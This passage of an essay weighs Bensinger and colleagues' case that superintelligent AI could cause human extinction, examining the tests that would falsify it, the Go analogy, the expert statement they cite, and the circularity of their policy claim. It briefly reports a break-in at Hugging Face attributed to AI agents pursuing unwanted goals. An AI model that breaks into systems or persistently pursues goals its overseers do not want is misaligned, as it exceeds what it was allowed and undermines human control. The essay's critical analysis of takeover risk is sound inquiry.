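Bensinger and colleagues state their condition more clearly. They would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, so they will have been at least partly wrong if it hasn't arrived by 2045. Their prediction of extinction would fail if someone built a superintelligence by today's methods and people survived. If the prediction is correct, nobody will be left to confirm it, so we need earlier signs. Their view would be less plausible if AI systems became steadily more obedient as they became more capable. The break-in at Hugging Face fits their view, though the Breakthrough Journal writers think the agents were using learned tactics and see little evidence of volition. Bensinger and colleagues' argument doesn't require volition, but it does require AI to pursue unwanted goals persistently and on a much larger scale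 than in the break-in.

Their evidence that AI won't stop at the human level is good for some tasks. In Go, for example, programs went from losing to weak professionals to beating the best in about a year. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and machines can practise it millions of times, which is much less true of running a country or fighting a war. Their appeal to experts is also weaker than it seems. The statement they cite, which many senior researchers signed, says that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Someone who put the risk at 5 per cent could sign that without agreeing that extinction is the expected result.

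If their claims are true, they support strong action more directly than Smith's claims support any policy, because a ban would remove the condition on which extinction depends. But their claim that a "sufficiently aggressive" policy can avert catastrophe is true by definition, since a policy that failed would not have been sufficient. It has the same fault as Smith's claim that whatever is possible will happen. They still have to show that governments could adopt a sufficient policy and enforce it without causing a different catastrophe. A reader who thinks extinction is unlikely, but not very unlikely, could reasonably support a treaty against superintelligence while opposing war over it.
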